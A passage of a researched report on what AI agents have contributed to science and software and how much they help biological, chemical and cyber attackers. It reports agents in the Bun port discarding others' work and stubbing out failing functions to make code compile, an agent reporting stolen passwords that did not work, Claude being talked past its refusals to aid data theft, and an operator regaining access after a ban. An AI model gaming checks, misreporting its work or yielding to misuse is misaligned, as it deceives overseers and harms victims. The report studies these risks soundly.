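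Better models may soon overcome these limits. Zhong and colleagues tested models from early 2026, and later that year agents produced mathematical results that went well beyond standard engineering. But those agents had a clear goal and could check their steps, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied also had to judge what would make a convincing answer.

### How much of the gain came from agents

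King observes that AI's most visible successes in science involve prediction. AlphaFold's public database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and a biologist can look one up without an agent. The AI used for rentosertib, zasocitinib and the Evo viruses was also mainly specialised tools. Most of the evidence for general-purpose agents in biology, such as Robin's cell experiments and GPT-Rosalind's test scores, is more preliminary.

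There are no agent-designed medicines, partly because agents capable of long research tasks are so new that a drug they proposed could hardly have reached phase 3. The lack of such medicines is therefore weak evidence about what agents will eventually achieve, but supporters can't yet count medicines among the benefits agents have delivered.

In mathematics and computing, general-purpose agents deserve most of the credit. A tool built for a single calculation could not have chosen an approach to the Riemann hypothesis, divided up the work and pursued hundreds of ideas. Specialised software still mattered, because without Lean the proofs would be much harder to trust. An automated scientist can also be specialised. King credits Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by forming hypotheses and testing them in its own experiments.

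Splitting credit into percentages can mislead when tools and agents depend on each other. Suppose a small laboratory finds a drug only because an agent runs a protein predictor that nobody there knows how to use. The laboratory needed both to find the drug, so either could be given 100% of the credit. A more useful measure of the agent's contribution is the difference between what people achieve with both and what they would achieve with the predictor alone.

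These advances also differ in how likely they were to happen without AI. Psoriasis patients would have had good new pills without zasocitinib, and the Copenhagen group was already studying the enzyme system. AI more plausibly made rentosertib possible, because researchers had not connected its target with fibrosis, but the drug's value depends on the phase 3 trial. The proof about the Riemann zeros is the strongest example of a discovery that agents made sooner than people would have, perhaps by many years, although it has no immediate practical use.

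Some of these achievements are also weak evidence about broad deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI obtained their best-known mathematical results with models that the public couldn't use. Buckmaster and Alpöge, and Gusev and Bernal Neira, provide better evidence for wide access because they got new results outside the AI companies' own research programmes. Their work didn't require answers about dangerous viruses or poisons, so graded access in biology would have barely affected it. Such limits would hinder a drug designer who needs toxicity predictions far more, and the benefits of agents are still hardest to measure in drug design.

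## What agents have contributed to software engineering

Programmers adopted agents early, and their tools record every change to a program, so researchers can measure the effects sooner than in medicine. Agents have greatly increased the amount of code developers produce and modestly increased the number of finished versions they release. Only what users gain from this software counts directly as a benefit, and there is little evidence yet that people use more software as a result.

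### Code written

Developers usually submit their work as pull requests, sets of proposed changes that colleagues can review before someone merges them into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers each opened an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

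Some of this growth might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. In simplified form, their preferred model is:

log(y) = a + m + βA + γ log(1 + C)

Here y is a developer's pull requests in a month, a is that developer's usual level, and m accounts for whatever affected all developers that month. A is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, and C is the number of AI-written lines the developer has accumulated up to the previous month. Starting to use AI raised monthly pull requests by about 12%. Including the further gain from accumulated use, pull requests in April 2026 were 1.46 times what the model predicts without AI.

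The size of this effect is uncertain, because productive developers also accumulate AI-written lines faster. When He and colleagues left out accumulated use and estimated a single average effect, their basic model gave a gain of 42%. Two stricter methods gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They argue that the stricter methods understate a gain that grows over time.

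The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. The gain was 44% in new projects and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. He et al. consider their results an upper bound for the industry.

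Estimates of how much code AI writes vary even more, partly because they count different things:

| Where | What AI wrote or helped write | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| The company in He and colleagues | Pull requests with the company's own AI label, April 2026 | About 90% |
| Python code in the US | Functions that a classifier attributed to AI | 29% |
| 224 organisations with AI projects | Pull requests with traceable AI use | 17% |
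| GitHub, the main site for sharing code | Saved changes written by Anthropic's Claude Code | About 4% |

The Python estimate comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), and the 4% comes from METR in February 2026. The 17% comes from *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) and is probably too low, because a developer can paste in a chatbot's code without leaving a trace. The 90% is self-reported, because the company decided which pull requests to label.

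A large share of AI-written pull requests also doesn't mean an equally large gain in output. If AI wrote 90% of the 44 pull requests that each developer opened in April 2026, it wrote about 40 and the developer wrote about 4. Before the mandate, each developer opened 21 a month, few of them written by AI. About 17 of the 40 therefore replaced work that people would have done themselves, and at most 23 were additional.

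### How much faster developers work

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI had saved them time. The tools in that trial were much weaker than today's agents, though critics of AI coding tools still cite the result.

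METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that the ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for this reason. AI would probably have helped most on these tasks, so METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger.

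METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An agent that cuts the time to build a chart from ten hours to one makes the work ten times as fast, but the person gains almost nothing if the chart is worth only an hour of their time.

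Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. METR's own staff, who knew that developers in the first trial had overestimated their speed, reported the smallest gains.

### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and followed their work through to release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption were much smaller at the later stages:

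| What developers produced | Autocomplete only | Agents working alongside the developer | All AI tools combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The combined figures also include agents that work on their own until a task is done. People may adopt a new tool when they are about to do more work, which would inflate the estimate of its effect. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other was followed by a rise of 23%, far less than the rise with agents.

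Their main explanation for the small increase in releases is that people still have to review changes, combine them and decide what to publish. Economists describe how well one input can replace another by an elasticity of substitution, σ. A value near zero means that more of one input is nearly useless without more of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25 between code from earlier stages and human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, output is:

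Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code increases tenfold, output rises by 26%, and even unlimited code would hardly raise it further. This limit need not last, because agents that took over more of the later work would ease it.

Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps have appeared on most of them since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't risen on any. A growing share of new apps fail to reach even a modest audience. Some may be poor and others useful but hard to find, and the data can't separate these explanations.

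The extra software may have value even though use is flat. People have limited time, so a better app may replace a worse one without raising total use. The marketplaces also leave out most of the software that companies write for their own staff or sell to other businesses. A hospital's new scheduling program might save its nurses hours every week without appearing in any app store.

### The port of Bun

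The rewrite of Bun shows how much code one engineer can now produce with agents. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's programmers had to release memory by hand, and their mistakes kept causing it to leak memory or crash. Rust prevents many of these mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that porting its 535,496 lines would have taken three engineers about a year. He says the team would never have done this, because it would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features.

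Sumner supervised the port over 11 days in May 2026, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then tested the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another copy applied their corrections.

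The agents needed close supervision. Early on, some of them ran commands that hid or discarded other agents' work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He mostly dealt with these problems by changing the instructions and letting the agents redo the work.

The main check on the result was Bun's existing tests, which could run on both versions because they were written in a third language, TypeScript. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and merged the new code once they all passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. He also compared a lot of the Rust code with the original himself. He could hardly have read all of it, since reading a million added lines at five seconds a line would take about 1,400 hours.

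The tests still missed some errors. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port but broke after it, and says the team has fixed them all. In one case, the agents put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the step ran during development but not for users.

In its first two months, the port had a modest effect on users. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster. In one demanding test, it used 609 MB of memory instead of 6,745 MB. In July the new version was still available only as a preview, but Claude Code had been using it since June. Sumner says Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, and otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found signs of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code.

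Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000, based on Anthropic's public prices. His figures are self-reported, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells the model he used. The project also suited agents unusually well because, unlike a team building something new, his team had an old program that defined what the new one should do and a huge set of tests that could detect most differences.

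### Review and security flaws

Someone has to check the additional code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company increasingly relied on AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
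| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

He and colleagues see evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same. They acknowledge that their measures miss many defects and the cost of maintaining the code. They also cite earlier research that found AI-written code more complex and more likely to need later repairs, and a controlled experiment in which other developers found such code no harder to maintain.

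Code written with AI often gets little review in open-source projects too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

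AI does not explain all of the lack of review, because some developers got little review before they had agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests made without AI, and that the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those made with AI. The gap disappeared when the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. But among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% when counting only projects active throughout the period.

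Security flaws are harder to detect than ordinary bugs, because a program can work normally for years until an attacker finds one. Merge and revert rates are therefore weak evidence of how secure code is. During the Bun port, an agent wrote code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice, an error that attackers can sometimes exploit. A reviewing agent caught it before the merge. The team later ran 11 rounds of AI security review and acted on the findings, but Sumner does not say how many flaws the reviews found or how serious those flaws were.

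Agents can increase the number of security flaws even if they make no more mistakes per line than people do. He and colleagues' model implies that developers using AI at the company they studied changed about 2.2 times as many lines a month as before. At a constant rate of flaws per line, they would also introduce 2.2 times as many flaws, and the company would have to catch more than half of them to keep the number reaching users from rising. AI reviewers may catch that many, but a reviewer built on the same model as the writer may miss the same mistakes.

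## How much AI helps with biological and chemical weapons

The case for broad deployment assumes that scarce materials and practical difficulties would stop most attackers even with an agent's help. AI has made novices much better at answering hard questions about dangerous biology, but in the one large trial in a physical laboratory, it did not clearly help them do the work. That trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones avoid some of the mistakes that held its participants back. There is much less evidence on chemical weapons, or on how much AI would help experts.

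### Obstacles between intent and attack

Anyone who wants to cause mass casualties with a pathogen or a poison faces several obstacles, and an agent could lower some of them much more than others:

| Obstacle | What makes it hard | What an agent could change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Sources are scattered, technical and sometimes wrong | A lot, by finding and explaining them |
| Materials | Laws and suppliers' checks restrict the most dangerous pathogens and chemicals | Little, because an agent can't supply a controlled material |
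| Hands-on skill | Laboratory work often fails for reasons that written instructions leave out | Something, by diagnosing failures or programming laboratory robots |
| Production | Making enough of a substance takes equipment, time and secrecy | Something, by giving technical advice |
| Delivery | The substance has to reach people in a harmful form | Unclear, because public studies have hardly tested it |

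If an attacker must overcome all five obstacles, the probability of a successful attack is P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅, where each p is the chance of overcoming one obstacle after overcoming the earlier ones. If each chance were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, one attempt in 100,000 would succeed. An agent that raised the chance of acquiring the knowledge to 50% would make success five times as likely, but still only one attempt in 20,000 would succeed.

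If an attacker has a probability p of overcoming an obstacle, removing it multiplies the chance of success by at most 1/p. For example, if a determined person already had an 80% chance of finding the necessary information online, perfect information would make success only 1.25 times as likely. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments should control materials rather than knowledge, provided the information is that easy to find and use. But small gains at several obstacles multiply, so an agent that raised the chance of overcoming each of four obstacles by 40% would make success nearly four times as likely.

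The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much practical obstacles can matter. In the early 1990s it had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, yet its attempts at biological attacks failed. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. An AI agent might have corrected some of the cult's scientific mistakes, but nobody can say how many of its other problems would have remained.

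### The laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial so far. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

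The participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks used a harmless virus to model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals, safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for the experiments, so they had to work out which materials and methods to use. They could try each task as often as they liked.

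Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference means very little, because two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

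After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI may therefore have slightly lowered the chance of success or greatly raised it. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35). Given the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, this would mean a rate of about 9% with AI, with a plausible range of 5% to 16%.

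Some partial results favoured AI more clearly. In the AI group, 69% of participants kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% in the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These results matter for an attacker with no deadline, because a person who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve.

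Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

### Wrong advice

The low success rate could mean that written advice cannot replace practical skill, or that the advice was bad. SecureBio and RAND tried to distinguish between these explanations by examining the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes their findings from one task, in which participants had to choose the right DNA parts and a method for joining them before doing any work at the bench. This step is purely computational, so a language model should have been able to help.

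According to the notebooks, only 29 people in the AI group used a combination of parts and method that could have worked. The original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right parts, but many of them had requested several parts and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench may have been 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56), and lack of manual skill may explain fewer of the failures than it first appeared. But people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might have done worse than 41% even with good advice.

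Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several consequential mistakes that earlier models made, and give better answers to poorly worded questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems likely, though better advice at the start could just move the failures to a later step.

Confident mistakes are especially a problem for novices, who can't recognise them. Joe Torres, one of the researchers behind the trial, says the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a model's instructions caused considerable confusion by mentioning a red button that the machine didn't have.

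### Tests on a computer

AI looks much more helpful when the task is to answer questions. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Each question typically lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies exactly which are true. Random guessing would succeed 1 time in 16 with four statements and about 1 in 1,000 with ten, so even a score of 30% takes considerable knowledge.

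Three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on parts of the test. In SecureBio's original 2025 results, OpenAI's o3, one of the models later used in the laboratory trial, scored about 44%. SecureBio reported in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, nearly three times the experts' average. That was about 3 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. It also did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on questions about human pathogens, but worse on two other biology tests. SecureBio saw no large jump in biological ability from earlier models.

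These scores leave out questions that the model refused to answer, so they measure what the model knows, not what a member of the public could get from it with all its safeguards working. The test also excludes explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses part of the test to evaluate another model, describes it as measuring risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

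In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology questions and computer tasks from eight sets, some taking up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had results from experts who used the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

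Ratios look large when the starting point is low. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so they still got most answers wrong. The comparison with experts may also make the novices look better than they are, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Even so, the increase is substantial, and the novices used models from mid-2025.

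In other studies, people wrote plans and experts graded them. In 2024, RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

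Anthropic found a larger effect with stronger models. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 on their plans with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but graders considered none of the plans fully viable. A plan is closer to an attack than a multiple-choice answer is, but an average score may hide a serious error that can make an otherwise good plan worthless.

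### Why the results differ

The gap between the laboratory trial and the computer tests is more likely due to the two studies measuring different abilities than to chance. The interval for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, just below 2.63, where the interval from Zhang and colleagues begins.

A test question already states the relevant facts in technical language, but a novice in the lab has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and judge whether to believe that answer. Each of these steps takes away some of the help the model could give. Zhang and colleagues saw this even on computer tasks, where the models alone often did better than novices using them. On the virology test, the novices with AI scored 28%, well below the best models alone.

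In a parallel from medicine, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports that language models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. If poor communication between people and models is the main problem, uplift could grow quickly as people get used to AI or as agents get better at asking for missing information, even if the models get no better at biology.

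Physical skill also matters, but how much is disputed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people wrongly treat all practical skill as a single obstacle. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or in weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells. But few of those novices completed the whole sequence in eight weeks, so learning the basic skills separately was not enough.

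Both kinds of test leave out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants practised the steps separately without combining them into a complete project. They didn't have to obtain anything restricted, work in secret, produce a large quantity or deliver it. The trial was easier than a real attack in these respects, but harder in others, because participants couldn't study outside the sessions, ask experts for help or continue after eight weeks. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a newer test of how well models plan laboratory work, is also limited because it does not directly measure whether the plans improve experimental results.

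### Agents that operate specialised tools

The participants in the laboratory trial asked models for advice and did the work themselves. An agent can also run specialised biological tools, so it could supply computing skills that a trained biologist lacks and help them attempt work that was previously beyond them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent combined with such a tool may have abilities that testing each separately would not reveal.

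Helping a few experts could add more risk than helping many novices. In an invented example, 10,000 novices each have a one-in-a-million chance of success, and 100 experts each have a one-in-a-thousand chance. Tripling the novices' chances would add 0.02 expected attacks, while raising the experts' chances by only 30% would add 0.03. A trial that finds a small effect on novices therefore doesn't show that AI adds little risk overall.

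In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven leading models. Many scored around 80% when asked to name a suitable tool for a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic research problem. The agents could also operate two protein tools, though most failed some of the time, often because they mishandled data. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably help, so a biologist's knowledge may be less useful for directing an agent than one might expect. Proprietary models, unlike open-weight ones, frequently refused the riskier tasks.

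Later results are stronger. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that described them. A version of the model without safeguards built tools that achieved 78% to 107% of the published performance. If agents can do this reliably, publishing a paper but withholding the software offers less protection than before.

Agents can also take over some manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote programs for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. The model used error messages to correct its first programs, and all three experiments then succeeded. The experiments covered one standard procedure, and three successes don't rule out a substantial failure rate. But the robot carefully handled the liquids, a skill novices in the trial had to learn, so access to robots could lower the skill barrier more than better advice would.

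These findings go beyond what an expert committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported in early 2025. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, the committee concluded that AI tools could design simple structures such as toxins, but that none could design a new virus from scratch, partly because suitable training data did not exist. The committee also stressed that a design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it.

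The Evo experiment later that year overturned the committee's conclusion for simple viruses that infect bacteria, but no public result has done so for viruses that infect people. The committee's point about production still stands, although robots that AI agents can program may weaken it.

### Requests from working scientists

Records of misuse give some idea of what people try to do with AI, beyond what tests show they could do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) adds that Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity in a 30-day period. The people in the five cases were working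 scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether any of them meant harm.

One scientist sought help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The work had links to a military research institute. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that Anthropic's classifier blocked the request and the company banned the associated accounts, but the operator behind them later regained access. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Classifiers kept the researcher from using the more capable models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones had given only limited help.

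Such research can also help scientists recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Anthropic blocked the work because it couldn't rule out a military purpose (The Indian Express, *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*). The cases are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to judge intent than of how many people are trying to build weapons. Anthropic also chose them because they were notable, and says they "aren’t typical misuse" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*). Still, they suggest that the users who most need watching may already have training and laboratories, unlike the novices in most trials.

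Some of the cases involved toxins, poisons made by living things, which fall between biological and chemical weapons. There is little public evidence on chemical weapons in general. Urbina's experiment stopped at proposing molecules, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that measures whether AI helps people with the chemistry. The results from biology may not apply to chemical weapons, because a contagious disease can spread from a small release, whereas a chemical attacker has to produce enough to harm each victim directly. Materials and production therefore probably limit chemical attacks more than knowledge does.

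### Two readings of the evidence

People who find the evidence reassuring give most weight to the laboratory trial, because it came closest to the real task. In that trial, unrestricted access to several leading models for eight weeks did not measurably help novices complete the sequence. Alex Sanderford of Anthropic sees an "enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act, according to Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, stresses that making a virus takes much more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping it works.

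Others think the same trial measured models that are now out of date. It was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, and some participants failed because of errors that newer models no longer make. David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford University, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company and said it suggested ways to make an attack worse that he had not thought to ask about. Nobody tried out those suggestions. RAND also became more concerned, concluding in 2025 that models released in 2024 could contribute meaningfully to the development of biological weapons.

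The two readings disagree more about what has happened since 2025 than about 2025 itself. The best estimate is that mid-2025 models helped novices modestly in the laboratory, and a very large benefit is unlikely. Models from 2026 probably help more, because they give better advice and can operate tools and robots. How much more is unknown, because nobody appears to have published a trial of them in a physical laboratory. There also seems to be no physical laboratory trial with experts, who might have benefited more than novices even from mid-2025 models because they could have recognised bad advice.

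Time is a bigger obstacle than money to running a trial like Active Site's. METR (2026) puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. But the trial occupied four people for over a year, and the results appeared six months after the last session. By then, developers had already released stronger models.

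## Whether agents help cyber attackers or defenders more

The practical obstacles that hinder biological attacks do little to hinder cyber attacks. The evidence is also better than in biology, because criminals and spies have been using AI agents against real organisations since 2025. Agents now find software flaws much faster than people fix them. This currently favours attackers, mainly when they target organisations that are slow to install fixes.

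### Two clocks

Attackers and defenders both start by finding flaws, so an agent that is good at searching code helps either side. Its developer could train it to refuse to write attack code, but defenders often need such code too, to prove that a flaw is real and that the repair works.

When a software company publishes a patch to repair a flaw, the patch reveals roughly where the flaw was, so attackers can work out how to break into systems that don't have it yet. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that a patch is public the moment it is released but "only protects you once you've installed it". If attackers build a working exploit, meaning a way to use the flaw, before an organisation installs the patch, the organisation is exposed until it does.

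Suppose attackers need 20 days to build an exploit. A hospital needs 10 days to test the repair and then waits another 20 for managers to approve it and for a night when staff can shut the system down. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. AI then makes building the exploit and testing the repair k times faster but leaves the wait unchanged, so the exposure in days is:

(10/k + 20) − 20/k = 20 − 10/k

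If k is 10, the hospital installs the repair after 21 days instead of 30, yet its exposure grows from 10 days to 19. Both sides' work sped up equally, but only the hospital had to wait for people. If it also cut that wait to one day, it would install the repair in two days, as fast as the attackers, and would have no exposure.

Real attackers can be faster than those in the example. In August 2026, security researchers had working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Attackers then used AI to help build exploits, list targets and attack hundreds of organisations, according to Business Standard. One attacker went from initial access to control of a whole network within minutes.

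### Crime and espionage with Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped with most stages of the attack, from breaking in to drafting the ransom notes, but a person ran the campaign and collected any money.

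Anthropic disclosed a more automated operation in November 2025. A group that the company linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made four to six decisions per campaign, choosing the targets and approving each new stage. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) calls this the first publicly reported large-scale operation of its kind. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for outsiders to verify the account.

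In the third case, the Israeli firm Gambit Security reported in February 2026 that an unidentified hacker had used Claude to break into several Mexican government agencies and steal about 150 gigabytes of data, including taxpayer and voter records. Claude refused some requests at first but eventually helped. Some of the agencies denied that anyone had broken in, so the size of the theft is uncertain.

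It is also uncertain how much these attackers needed AI. A state espionage group could have broken into some of its targets without it, and criminals were extorting hospitals long before agents existed. AI's clearest contribution was to let very few people do work that would normally take a team. Anthropic could investigate the two 2025 operations because the attackers used its service, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with the developer, so these two cases may not be typical.

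### Google's November 2026 report

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers moving from prompting models to running multi-agent systems. Google's analysts found an unprotected server with a system called exploit_agent, which examined new patches for popular web applications, worked out what each patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. The analysts said this was the first time they had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop". Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the server also held stolen data and comments in Russian. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

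Google did not say who the operator was or how many organisations it had attacked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google also did not establish that an exploit written by the system led to the data theft. The server held other hacking tools that could have been used instead. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's writers, told Information Age that the attackers had automated every step up to gaining unauthorised access, but the published details do not confirm this. The system also targeted flaws that already had patches, so an organisation that installed them promptly would have been safe from those attacks.

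Google's earlier reports describe less complete automation. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which the company believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw that has no fix yet. Google thinks it may have prevented the mass attack the exploit was meant for. In September, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported Google's finding that attackers had used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass password theft in under six hours.

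AI agents have weaknesses that help defenders. Google's analysts say the agents "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Many exploits written by AI don't work. After developers released fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, hundreds of faulty exploits appeared online. Security researchers still had to spend time checking each one.

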